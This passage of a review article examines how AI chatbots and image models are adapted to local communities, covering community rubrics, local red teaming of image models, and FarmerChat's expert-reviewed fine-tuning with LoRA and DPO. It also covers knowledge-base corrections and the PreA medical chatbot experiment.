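Neither study directly tests whether an automated judge can stand in for the community, because GPT-4o had to match only one researcher and each scorer had to match only one lead. A direct test would show new pictures to several residents who had no part in writing the rubric or rating the training pictures. If the judge agreed with each resident about as often as the residents agreed with one another, it could reasonably take over routine checks. The present figures justify letting a judge sort many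 pictures, but not letting it approve them for publication.

### Facts a model can learn and wishes it has to be told

Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write rubrics. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen for "visual feedback", which is of little use to a blind person. Its mridangam rubric left out the black disc. Its saree rubric was nearly right, except that it allowed silk where residents insisted on cotton. These are factual mistakes, and better models should make fewer of them. The image models show signs of this. GPT-Image-1, the most recent of the five, drew nine acceptable guide canes out of ten and five acceptable mridangams out of ten, while the other four drew no acceptable mridangams. None of the five drew an acceptable racing boat.

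Other standards reflect what a community wants shown, beyond what is accurate. Braille notetakers come with either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, so a picture of either is accurate. The blind participants preferred pictures of the braille keyboard because it draws attention to touch and supports their case for more public spending on accessible technology. A model could not infer this preference from facts about notetakers alone. Johnson and colleagues use this example to argue, convincingly, that communities will still have a role when models have all the facts. However, their final rubric accepts both keyboards, so the preference does not affect the score.

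The Kenyan lead for vision impairment had similar wishes. The organisation wanted pictures of blind pupils using their devices and learning alongside sighted classmates, partly to counter the belief that educating blind children is pointless because they will not find jobs. The lead would rate a respectful classroom scene highly even if the braille device was badly drawn. Under the British rubric, invalid braille is enough to fail a picture of a notetaker. The same picture could therefore pass in one community and fail in the other without either being wrong. A model may learn to predict such wishes, as the scorers do to some extent, but people have to state them first and say when they change.

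### Audit tools designed by teachers in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of their teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu. The participants examined outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, discussed their concerns and sketched tools to help them catch problems. One output was a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a fruit associated with colonial-era plantations. Another was an account of Captain Cook's visit that mentioned growing "tensions" but left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of Hawai'i Island.

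The educators had five main concerns about how AI presents Hawai'i:

- plain errors, such as mixing up two traditional stories about the hero Maui
- superficial local colour
- history told from a Western point of view
- pictures of classrooms in which every child looks Polynesian
- Hawaiian culture shown as a thing of the past

The examples may have steered the discussion, since the researchers had picked them to illustrate such faults. But half the participants said they had themselves come across bias in AI outputs.

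The most distinctive of their three designs traces the genealogy of a source. An ordinary citation names the author, but these educators also wanted to know who taught the author and who taught that teacher, because a proverb or story can have several legitimate interpretations and they use lineage to decide which to trust. A more knowledgeable model might cite sources more accurately and still leave out this lineage.

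A second design shows whose perspectives an answer includes and whose are missing. Zhao and colleagues warn that labelling a false account of history as one perspective among several could make it look respectable. Such a tool also can't search for a missing perspective that nobody has thought to name. The third design puts a bright warning on doubtful passages and lets pupils say what kind of bias they think they have found, so it also serves as a lesson.

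None of this has been tested, because the project produced drawings and a plan for a browser extension rather than a working tool. The hardest problem may be that some teachers know less than others. Some participants saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle. In one workshop, participants had never heard of the *'ohe kapala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not have known that the AI's picture of it was wrong. The plan is therefore to send doubtful outputs to more experienced community members. A good first trial would give teachers who have recently moved to Hawai'i a mix of sound and flawed outputs, with and without the tool, and count how many flaws they catch.

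### Fine-tuning an image model together

In the Beyond Bias workshops, participants changed the model instead of scoring it. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) reports that the project, a collaboration between the company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, held nine workshops with over 200 participants, including artists and cultural practitioners. They assembled small sets of images and used them to train add-ons, called LoRAs, for an existing image model, Flux. A LoRA adjusts a model's behaviour by training a small number of extra weights, so people without much technical skill can make one with a simple tool. Participants then compared the results with those of ordinary commercial models.

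For example, when asked for a Mughal miniature, the commercial models tended to produce a generic Indian royal court, with symmetrical palaces and ornate clothes but little of the dense storytelling of real miniatures. With their own tools, participants made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. Participants express their standard through the training images they choose, so nobody has to write down what makes a miniature good. That suits artists, who may recognise that something is wrong more easily than they can describe it. But it also makes the standard harder for outsiders to examine or dispute than a rubric.

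The evidence that the fine-tuned models are better is the participants' own impressions, reported by people who worked on the project. Prasad and colleagues count more than 1,600 generation runs, which shows that people used the tools a good deal but not whether the pictures were good. In a stronger test, miniature painters who had not taken part would compare pictures from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. The test would also need prompts that the participants had not practised on, since a model trained on a few images can reproduce their look without learning much about the tradition.

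### Editorial standards as instructions

Professional groups often already have written standards. If a newspaper wants an AI tool to draft summaries of its articles, its editors could turn the house style guide into prompt instructions, such as attributing every accusation to a named source and keeping the reporter's "may" and "reportedly". A rule such as "be fair" would take more work. The editors would have to collect unfair summaries, agree on what was wrong with each and write narrower rules, such as including the accused person's reply whenever the article has one.

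Staff can read the rules and change them the same afternoon, which is a practical advantage over a trained scorer. But models don't always follow the rules, as the KrishokTech test of safety instructions showed. To test the newspaper's rules, editors could mark unlabelled summaries written with and without them, in random order, and count the breaches of each rule. They should also look for new faults, since a tool told to attribute everything may start inventing sources.

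### Local red teaming

When someone in Ghana asked for a picture of an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery, an image model produced a white man operating on a sheep. The Ewe are an ethnic group, but the model apparently processed the name as the English word for a female sheep. The example comes from a *red-teaming* exercise, in which people search for prompts that make a system fail. AI companies usually assign this work to their own staff or hired experts, who may not know enough about Ghana to try such a prompt.

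For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) recruited students at four universities, in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. After workshops on AI safety, the students wrote prompts, looked at 12 pictures from several models for each prompt, and submitted those they considered harmful with an explanation. Teaching staff checked the submissions. More than 500 students contributed 26,139 pairs of prompts and pictures. The collection can't be used to estimate how often the models fail, because students submitted only the pictures they considered harmful.

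Many of the failures were errors of fact. The goddess Saraswati appeared with a guitar instead of a veena, and a request for Diwali produced scenes from Holi, a different festival. In other images, people broke local rules of conduct. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and expected to see a child touching an elder's feet, but the image showed a child shaking hands. Students also objected to pictures of people entering a temple in sandals, and students in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand.

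To see whether local recruitment made a difference, Rastogi and colleagues compared their collection with that of Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge whose participants came mostly from North America. Only 83 prompts from the earlier collection also appeared in the new one. The online challenge had a larger share of prompts that mentioned something specific to a culture, 74% compared with 58%. But its references were mostly to art, and one prolific participant wrote much of the material that differed from the students'. The students wrote more about food, places, rituals, law and social life. Local recruitment seems to have widened the range of subjects without making cultural references more common.

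The students were not entirely free to define harm themselves. They used the same form as the online challenge, which listed harms to choose from, and most of the local standards appeared in comments from students who ticked "Other". In Nigeria, only 0.3% of submissions had such comments, so the researchers left that country out of this part of the analysis. A language model made the first grouping of the comments, and Rastogi and colleagues admit that it may have missed themes unfamiliar in the West. The work was also hard on some students. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

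Some submissions leave it unclear what the model should have done. One showed Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which breaks a taboo in Ghana, but the prompt had asked for that scene. A newspaper reporting on someone who had broken the taboo might want such a picture. Rastogi and colleagues leave the question open. The model could draw the scene and mention the taboo, so that a user who didn't know about it can reconsider the request. The fishermen might prefer a refusal, but the project didn't ask them because it recruited only university students.

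## How does a correction change what the model says?

A chatbot doesn't usually learn from a correction right away. The corrected answer goes into a log, and later answers stay the same until a developer puts the correction somewhere the system will use it. There are five main places to put it. The costs and times below are rough because teams vary so much in size and skill.

| Where the correction goes | Cost and speed | How to undo it |
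|---|---|---|
| One reply | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | Send another message, if the user hasn't acted yet |
| The prompt | Almost nothing, and it works from the next question | Delete the line |
| A glossary | Days or weeks of work with people who speak the dialect | Change or delete the entry |
| The knowledge base | An expert's time to find or write the text, which works once the system can search it | Delete the text and any copies |
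| The weights | Weeks or months, mostly spent preparing data | Return to the earlier model, which loses every other correction from the same training |

Editing one reply helps only the person who receives it. If an officer deletes a banned spray from one farmer's draft, the model can still recommend the same spray to a neighbour who asks the next morning. The other four routes change what later users read.

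### Dialect words in a prompt and in a glossary

The developers of VetBot, an Indian veterinary chatbot, tried an easy fix that they couldn't sustain. VetBot's staff reported that farmers in Tamil Nadu used dialect words that it didn't recognise, including different words for "fever", and the developers added these words to the prompt. According to Dennison and colleagues, the cases multiplied until the team could no longer keep up, so it asked farmers to adapt to the chatbot by using "standard Tamil".

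A current model can read a much longer prompt and probably already knows more dialect, so the list might last longer. Somebody would still have to collect the words, and a project with fewer than 500 users has few people to do it.

FarmerChat, a farming chatbot run by the non-profit Digital Green, had more resources. It has over a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026). Many farmers in the Indian state of Bihar speak Bhojpuri, which language models handle far worse than Hindi. The team helped compile a glossary of Bhojpuri words that farmers commonly use in place of Hindi ones, and the software converts these words to Hindi before the model processes the question. This was much easier than training a Bhojpuri model, and the team has been building similar glossaries for other regions.

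A glossary works best when a word has one meaning. In The IDEMS Podcast's *An Interview with Rikin Gandhi from Digital Green*, Gandhi, the organisation's chief executive, gives the example of the *bigha*, a unit of land whose size varies across Bihar. To tell a farmer how much fertiliser to buy for two bighas, a system needs the farmer's district as well as a definition of the word. One expert interviewed by Dennison and colleagues considered it "almost impossible", at least for now, for a service as large as FarmerChat to manage expressions understood only in a small area.

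### Corrections in a knowledge base

A missing fact is often easier to fix than a missing dialect. When the state of Rajasthan introduced LADO, a scheme that pays families with a baby girl, health workers asked ASHABot about it and got no useful answer. Experts noticed this in the logs and added the policy to the knowledge base, which made it available to every health worker who asked afterwards.

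Developers can also correct a system by restricting what it searches. The government of Andhra Pradesh wants farmers to use natural methods rather than chemicals, so FarmerChat searches only the state's documents when it answers farmers there. This makes the advice consistent with state policy, but a farmer who wants to compare a chemical treatment with a natural one may have to ask someone else.

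A correction to one entry can leave related entries wrong, as CataractBot's conflicting advice on head baths showed. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this problem at the engineering company Bosch, described in *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases*. When an expert corrects one description, a language model infers what the expert meant, finds other entries that depend on the same term and drafts changes to them. The expert must approve each step before the next one starts.

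They tested the tool on a public list of drug names with 240 simulated edits, of which 160 should have spread to other entries. It handled 159 of these and found every entry that needed changing. However, six of the edits also retrieved 139 unrelated entries. An edit to tretinoin, for example, retrieved entries for isotretinoin, a different drug whose name contains "tretinoin". Better search should prevent this mistake. The four engineers who tried the tool on semiconductor data raised a more general concern. They wanted to see how far a change would reach before they approved it, but the screen showed them little more than a number and a list.

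### From farmers' questions to reviewed answers

Digital Green has published the most detailed account of how corrections to farming advice get into a model's weights. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that began with real questions from FarmerChat. Reviewers in four countries have checked more than 25,000 answers. The study used 11,966 of them, all from Bihar.

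Software first groups similar questions. About 20% of question types account for 70% of the traffic, so reviewing the common ones improves many conversations quickly. Reviewers also see unusual questions, low-confidence answers, and problems that earlier reviewers flagged.

The four reviewers have worked for five to ten years as extension officers, non-profit agronomists or farmer trainers. They score each answer from 1 to 5 on factual accuracy, clarity, tone, safety and relevance to the farmer's situation. They then mark the passages that need changing and write a better version, called a "Golden Answer", with details such as locally approved pesticides and Bihar's planting dates. If these four did all the work, each reviewed about 3,000 answers, not counting any double-checking.

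Digital Green checks the reviewers' scoring. Two people independently score 20% of the answers, and a senior agronomist decides when their scores differ by more than one point on any of the five criteria. Another 10% of the queue consists of *control pairs*, which are questions and answers that reviewers have already scored. These show whether a reviewer has become stricter or more lenient. The team also meets occasionally to compare standards. It excludes answers that recommend banned pesticides, leave out necessary safety instructions or contain gender-insensitive language.

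Reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses, but less often on choices such as organic or chemical treatment. When both choices are legitimate, the team keeps both, which seems sensible because forcing one answer would present a reviewer's preference as fact. The checks are more thorough than those most projects in this field describe, but about four in five answers still depend on one person's judgement.

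### Splitting an answer about urea

An example based on one in the paper shows what happens next. A farmer asks how to fertilise rice, and the model replies with the vague advice to apply fertiliser appropriately. The reviewer's version recommends 120 kg of urea per hectare, in two doses, 21 and 45 days after transplanting, on moist soil. A language model splits this into five "Golden Facts":

1. Rice needs 120 kg of urea per hectare.
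2. The farmer should divide it into two doses.
3. The first dose is due 21 days after transplanting.
4. The second dose is due 45 days after transplanting.
5. The soil should be moist beforehand.

The software merges facts that differ only in wording, which shortens the list by about 15%. It then looks for contradictions, such as two different doses for the same job or instructions both to water daily and not to. Serious contradictions go back to the experts. The 11,966 answers produced 110,723 facts, or about nine per answer.

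Splitting makes each fact easier to check, but it can separate a dose from its date. If the trained model later gives the 120 kg and the 21 days but leaves out that there are two doses, a farmer could apply the whole amount at once. Elsewhere in the paper, Singh and colleagues give a safer version of the fact, which recommends a first dose of 60 kg per hectare at 21 days. It is safer because it still makes sense when the other facts are missing.

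### What training does to the weights

Digital Green fine-tunes the model on pairs that each consist of a question and its approved facts. The standard measure of error in this kind of training, the supervised loss, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log \pi_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here θ is the set of weights that training can change, and *n* is the number of examples. Example *i* has a question, $x_i$, and an approved text of $T_i$ tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The token at position *t* is $y_{i,t}$, and the tokens before it are $y_{i,<t}$. The term $\pi_\theta(\ldots)$ is the probability the model gives the approved token at that position.

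Suppose the approved text contains "a first dose of 60 kg" and the model gives "60" a probability of 5%. That token adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 60%, it adds about 0.5. The formula gives every token the same weight, so a low probability on the dose adds no more to the loss than the same probability on an unimportant word.

Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so Singh and colleagues used LoRA, the method from the Beyond Bias image workshops:

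$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*W* is one of the model's original tables of weights, with *d* rows and *k* columns, and *W′* is the table the model uses after training. Training leaves *W* fixed and changes only two other tables, *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns. The *rank*, *r*, determines how large *B* and *A* are, and α determines how strongly they affect the result. Singh and colleagues set *r* to 8 and α to 16, so *W′* is *W* plus twice the product *BA*. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

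LoRA makes a round of training easy to undo, because removing *BA* restores the original model. But no part of *BA* contains only the urea correction, so to withdraw that correction alone, the team would have to remove it from the training data and retrain. An engineer interviewed by Dennison and colleagues said about 80% of the effort of fine-tuning went into collecting and preparing data, so good records of each correction probably matter more than the cost of computing.

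The fine-tuned model produces only a list of facts. A second model turns the list into a friendly reply of 150 to 300 words, with instructions not to add its own advice. This "stitching" step lets the team adjust the tone without retraining the model that supplies the facts. It raised the safety score given by an automated judge from 3.44 to as much as 4.10 out of 5. However, the second model can leave out a fact or add one. The paper's example of a bad reply contains advice about neem oil and natural predators that was in none of the approved facts.

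### Training on a choice between two answers

FarmerChat's reviewers also compare two answers side by side, choose the better one and write down why. Singh and colleagues used these choices to improve the prompts. A companion paper from 2026 covers training on the choices, applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to farming advice.

A common way to train on such choices is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. *Jais 2* (2026) describes an Arabic language model trained this way on more than 200,000 pairs of answers. The loss, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sets it out, is

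$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

𝔼 means an average over all the pairs in the data. In each pair, *x* is the question, $y_w$ is the answer the reviewer preferred and $y_l$ is the one the reviewer rejected. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of that model from before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the fixed copy.

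At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can also fall when both answers become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The formula doesn't use the reviewer's written reasons.

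An edited answer can also serve as this kind of data, since the reviewer evidently preferred the new version to the draft. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a model can learn from one edit in three ways. The new text is an example to copy, the two versions form a preference pair, and the number of changes measures how bad the draft was. If a busy reviewer corrects a dose but leaves the rest of a poor answer alone, the result is a bad example to copy but still better than the draft.

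Misra and colleagues trained models in these different ways and let the system favour whichever needed the least editing during use. On two writing tasks with simulated users, this combination did better than any single method. Counting changes would be risky in farming, though. Singh and colleagues give the example of an insecticide whose right dose is 0.5 ml per litre. An answer recommending 5 ml is ten times too strong, but correcting it takes only a couple of keystrokes.

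### How much the training changed FarmerChat's answers

Singh and colleagues tested the models on 1,197 questions kept out of training. *Recall* is the share of the expert's facts that appear in the model's answer, and *precision* is the share of the model's facts that appear in the expert's. If the model gives three facts about urea and two of them match the expert's five, recall is 40% and precision is 67%. F1 combines the two into one score, here 50%, and is low if either is low.

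The table shows the results for GPT-4o Mini. The larger training sets also contain *synthetic data*, answers that software generated from manuals, videos, web pages and other language models.

| Training data | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| 12,000 human-reviewed examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| 42,000 mixed examples | 39.3% | 54.0% | 45.5% |
| 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
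| 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |

Training on the reviewers' answers almost doubled recall. A typical expert answer contains about nine facts, of which the untrained model covered two or three and the trained model four or five. Precision, the share of the model's facts that match the expert's, fell by 11 points, partly because the trained model included more facts. Singh and colleagues estimate that fine-tuned models give about 40% more facts per answer, which would mean about 1.8 times as many facts that match nothing the expert wrote.

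They accept this trade-off because leaving out a dose or a safety warning is worse than adding something slightly irrelevant. This is reasonable if the extra facts are true. An unmatched fact may be sound advice that the expert didn't mention, or it may be wrong. On 200 questions about pesticides, about three answers from the trained system contradicted the experts, compared with about six from untrained models, but these numbers are too small to be conclusive. A better check would be to have experts sort a few hundred unmatched facts into right, wrong and irrelevant.

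The same corrections did very little for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Its recall rose from 13.4% to 15.1%, still well below that of the untrained GPT-4o Mini. A project therefore can't assume that corrections that work in one model will work in another.

In a separate comparison, four agronomists preferred the trained GPT-4o Mini's answer to the untrained one's in 203 of 308 cases, or 65.9%. They didn't know which model had written which answer. A margin this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the agronomists had to choose even when the answers seemed equally good. Each also saw different questions, so the study couldn't measure how often they would have agreed.

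### Why more data first made the model worse

Adding synthetic examples didn't improve the model steadily. With 62,000 examples it did worse than with no training, and with 130,000 it recovered. Singh and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of weaker data pulled the model away from the experts' standard, while a very large amount contained enough regular patterns to offset the noise.

This is possible, but four training sets is a small number for finding a threshold. The sets may also have drawn their synthetic answers from different sources, and the paper reports only one result for each set. Training several models on each set, with the same mix of sources across all sets, would show whether the dip at 62,000 is real.

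The case for using the 130,000 examples is also weaker than their F1 suggests. Their F1 is less than one point higher than that of the human-reviewed set, and their recall is 6.5 points lower. If recall matters more, as Singh and colleagues argue, the 12,000 reviewed examples are the better choice for GPT-4o Mini. Using only the reviewed examples also gives the reviewers more influence, because these examples would make up less than a tenth of the largest set even if it included all of them.

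### Agreement with the reviewers

The test favours the trained model because the same reviewers' answers served as both the training examples and the marking key. If the reviewers always remind farmers to check that the soil is moist, the trained model learns to include that reminder, and its recall rises on every question about fertiliser even if its advice is otherwise no better. If the reviewers recommended 120 kg of urea where the soil needed 90, a model that repeated their mistake would score better than one that gave the right amount.

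Double review and control pairs don't remove this problem, because they measure whether reviewers agree with one another and with their own past scores, not whether they are right. The agronomists who preferred the trained model's answers may also have written the training data. Many test questions probably also resemble training questions, since both came from the same pool of common queries.

Agreement with experienced local reviewers is still worth having, because it is much of what Digital Green wanted and because the reviewers are probably a better authority than a general model on questions such as which pesticide Bihar allows. After training, scores fell slightly on two tests that don't use the reviewers' answers. On one of these, which checks facts against Wikipedia, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68. Singh and colleagues think Wikipedia contains too little about local farming to show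 the improvement, though they accept that the trained model may simply be making more claims that nobody can verify there.

A fairer test would use answers written by agronomists from another institution in Bihar who had never seen FarmerChat's training data. A trial could also follow what happens in the fields. Digital Green reports a 2025 survey in which 70% of farmers applied FarmerChat's recommendations within 30 days. This suggests that farmers take the advice seriously, but it does not show whether the corrected model's advice is better.

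### Fine-tuning compared with searching for the same facts

Digital Green could have put the Golden Facts in a knowledge base and let an ordinary model search them. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, and they call a direct comparison important future work. Without it, the rise in recall shows that the reviewers' facts helped, but not that they needed to be in the weights. Singh and colleagues also suggest that training may partly bring out knowledge the model already had. If so, a prompt that asked for doses, dates and methods could have achieved some of the same effect without the facts.

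Retrieval is the obvious alternative because most similar services use it. *Building AI based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2025) describes five pilot projects in Kenya and Bihar, all of which searched collections of selected farming texts. FarmerChat has also used retrieval. AIKosh, an Indian government site, describes FarmerChat as a retrieval system over expert-verified material, with continuing training on experts' feedback. Digital Green's own 2026 statement, however, emphasises fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini to save money.

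Dennison and colleagues report that FarmerChat's developers tried LoRA, which kept much of the improvement in quality at a lower cost than full fine-tuning. But it slowed replies too much for deployment.

Singh and colleagues suggest keeping stable principles in the model's weights and looking up facts that change, such as pesticide approvals. This is probably the best division, but the two methods need testing together. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports an experiment that made a thousand separate changes to a model's knowledge. A cautiously tuned LoRA version still answered multiple-choice questions as well as before, but was substantially worse at judging which retrieved document to believe. One round of training on farming facts may not have this effect. If it did, a farmer could get an outdated rule even though the new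 one was in the knowledge base.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that retrieval-based methods performed well after both single changes and long series of changes. This favours retrieval for facts that change often. For a fair comparison on farming, Digital Green could give the same model the same facts through retrieval and through changes to its parameters, then test both versions on the same 1,197 questions. It could then change 50 doses and measure how long each version takes to give the new doses.

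The base models in the study are also old. GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B all date from 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another older model, reached an F1 of 48.2% with no farming training, only 3.6 points below what GPT-4o Mini scored after training on the reviewed answers. Two newer models in the study, Qwen 3 235B and Kimi K2, both from 2025, scored below 25%, but barely half of what they wrote was relevant to the question, so they may have had trouble with the prompt rather than with farming.

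A current model might therefore need fewer of these corrections. Gandhi told the IDEMS Podcast that Digital Green may no longer need to tune what it was tuning six months earlier. The reviewed answers would still have some value, because the team also uses them to test each new model on farmers' actual questions.

### Edits that teach a model to invent facts

Some corrections are right but make bad training data. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 edited notes from a product that drafts medical records for doctors to correct. They estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, doctors had added information that the model had no way of knowing, such as a test result that had just arrived. Adding that result improves the patient's record, but a model trained to produce the edited note learns to write down test results it hasn't seen.

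Jeong and colleagues had a language model edit draft hospital summaries to match ones doctors had written, then trained three small models on the edited versions. All three then covered more of what the doctors considered important, but they also made more claims that the patient's earlier notes didn't support. The accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale from 1 to 5.

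Removing the unsupported additions before training prevented most of this damage and kept much of the benefit. Nurse practitioners compared the untrained model's summaries with those of the trained models for ten patients. They judged the untrained model's summary better supported by the notes than that of the model trained on all the edits in eight cases. The model trained only on the supported edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's in nine cases. The edits were simulated and probably heavier than a busy doctor would make, so the damage in real use may be smaller.

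If a reviewer adds the usual urea schedule for Bihar to a model's farming advice, the model should learn it, because it applies to other farmers too. But an officer who knows that one farmer's field floods in July might tell that farmer to wait before spreading urea. If that advice goes into the training data without the reason, the model may also tell farmers with dry fields to wait, which is an example of spillover.

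Sorting the edits afterwards is difficult. The software that Jeong and colleagues used matched clinicians' judgments about 78% of the time on whether the notes supported an edit. On whether an edit reflected one doctor's personal style, it matched them for only 13 of 25 edits, and the clinicians themselves were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. Asking reviewers at the time of the edit would probably be more reliable. They could tick a box to show whether the change applies to everyone or only to one person. CataractBot's senior surgeon in effect made this distinction by removing one patient's dates before adding an answer to the knowledge base.

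## Does co-design with local people work better than training on local data?

FarmerChat's reviewers corrected thousands of answers before any model learned from them. A cheaper way to adapt a model to a place is to train it on recordings of local professionals talking to people. A Chinese research team tried this with a medical chatbot called PreA, and the chatbot got much worse. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the team (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that co-design with local people works better. Their experiment is good evidence that training on the recordings did harm, but much weaker evidence that co-design helped, because local people had helped design both of the versions they compared.

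### How PreA works and who shaped it

Many Chinese patients go straight to a large hospital without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with no referral letter. PreA writes one after the patient or a relative talks or types to it on a phone for about three and a half minutes. It asks about symptoms and medical history, proposes one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggests tests. The specialist reads its report just before seeing the patient.

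PreA runs on GPT-4o mini, the small model that Digital Green fine-tuned for farming, but the PreA team shaped its behaviour mainly through prompts and supporting software. In the first round of co-design, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 physicians and 38 nurses from 11 provinces tried to provoke bad answers, and the team revised the prompts in response.

The workshops showed that ordinary medical notes often omit details such as a patient's other illnesses, so the team designed the report to include them. Local feedback led to a target of eight to ten exchanges per conversation. Primary care physicians helped the team choose the questions that yield the most information. In a pilot, this cut consultations by about half, to under four minutes. Participants also helped define the criteria for a good consultation, which were efficiency, recognising what the patient needs,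 clarity, completeness and friendliness.

For the second round, the team used virtual patients, programs that simulate a patient from a written profile. A language model generated 600 profiles based on real cases, and five clinicians checked them all. The team used 300 to improve PreA and kept the other 300 for the comparison with training on local data.

### What the model learned from 515 consultations

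The 515 recordings came from rural clinics and urban health centres in the same 11 provinces, with average lengths ranging from about 1.6 to 4.0 minutes. Local members of the co-design team tidied the transcripts, which were full of interruptions and unfinished sentences. Tao and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of PreA on them and ran both versions on the 300 reserved patients. Experts scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5 without being told which version had produced them.

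| | PreA | PreA after training on the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Test ordering | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The trained copy gave no diagnosis in 90 of the 300 cases (30.0%) and failed to suggest necessary tests in 118 (39.3%). It also skipped questions that guidelines recommend and left out basic facts such as age and sex, and its tone became unfriendly.

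Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the words in its training examples, whatever their quality. If a doctor with two minutes per patient skips half the questions, the model learns to skip them too. *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, a post by the research team, describes the recordings as full of the shortcuts that overworked doctors have to take.

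Part of the explanation may be that a transcript contains only what people said aloud. A doctor can see that a patient is a woman of about sixty without asking, and may press on her abdomen, reach a conclusion and write a prescription without naming the disease. In a related set of 110 recorded consultations from the same provinces, doctors carried out a physical assessment in 39.1% of cases. A model trained only on transcripts could learn to leave out the age and the diagnosis even from a doctor who had done everything properly. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the doctors themselves failed to reach a diagnosis.

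### The missing comparison

The trained copy started as the co-designed PreA, including its prompts, so the experiment compares co-design alone with co-design followed by training on recordings. This table shows the diagnosis scores for the combinations the team tried, and which combinations have no result.

| Who shaped the instructions | No further training | Training on ordinary recordings | Training on consultations corrected by experts |
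|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | No result | No result | No result |
| Developers and local people | 4.67 | 2.47 | No result |

The gap at the top left matters most. If GPT-4o mini with a page of instructions from one competent doctor also scored about 4.6, co-design would have added nothing to the quality of the diagnoses. That is quite possible, since the medical knowledge comes mostly from the underlying model, and most doctors would think to tell it to list likely diagnoses and suitable tests. Testing this on the same 300 virtual patients would cost little. A current model would be worth including too, since newer models probably need less guidance.

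Tao and colleagues also explain that when the co-designed prompts conflicted with the recordings used for fine-tuning, the model tended to follow the recordings. For example, if the prompt asked for a diagnosis but the doctors in the recordings rarely stated one, the model often stated none. This is a danger of training on such material, but it may have a simple remedy. The team could have added a complete referral report to the end of each transcript, so that the model learned local ways of speaking without learning to stop early.

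The scoring favoured the co-designed version too. During development, the expert panel had judged PreA's reports on a co-designed scale, and any score below 3 led to further changes. The same panel then scored the comparison. The virtual patients imitated difficulties that community participants had described, and the team had already adjusted PreA on 300 similar virtual patients. Blinding may not have helped much if the trained copy was recognisably curt. These advantages could explain much of the 0.7-point gap in history-taking, but they are a poor explanation for the gap of more than two points in diagnosis, because a report with no diagnosis would score low on almost any scale.

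### A chatbot that local recordings helped

Developers can still build a good chatbot from recordings of hurried staff. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024) describes a reception chatbot for hospitals in Wuhan and Shenzhen. Its developers collected 35,418 exchanges between patients and staff. Some of the nurses were as brusque as the doctors in the PreA recordings. When one patient asked to see an examination report, the nurse snapped that reading reports was someone else's job. About 14% of the exchanges involved repeated questions and answers.

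The developers also compiled facts about each hospital, such as where blood tests take place and which clinics open only in the morning. On 7,084 test questions, the chatbot scored higher than the nurses for empathy (4.12 against 3.39) and completeness (3.85 against 3.40), and about the same for safety. On administrative questions, though, the nurses' answers were slightly more complete.

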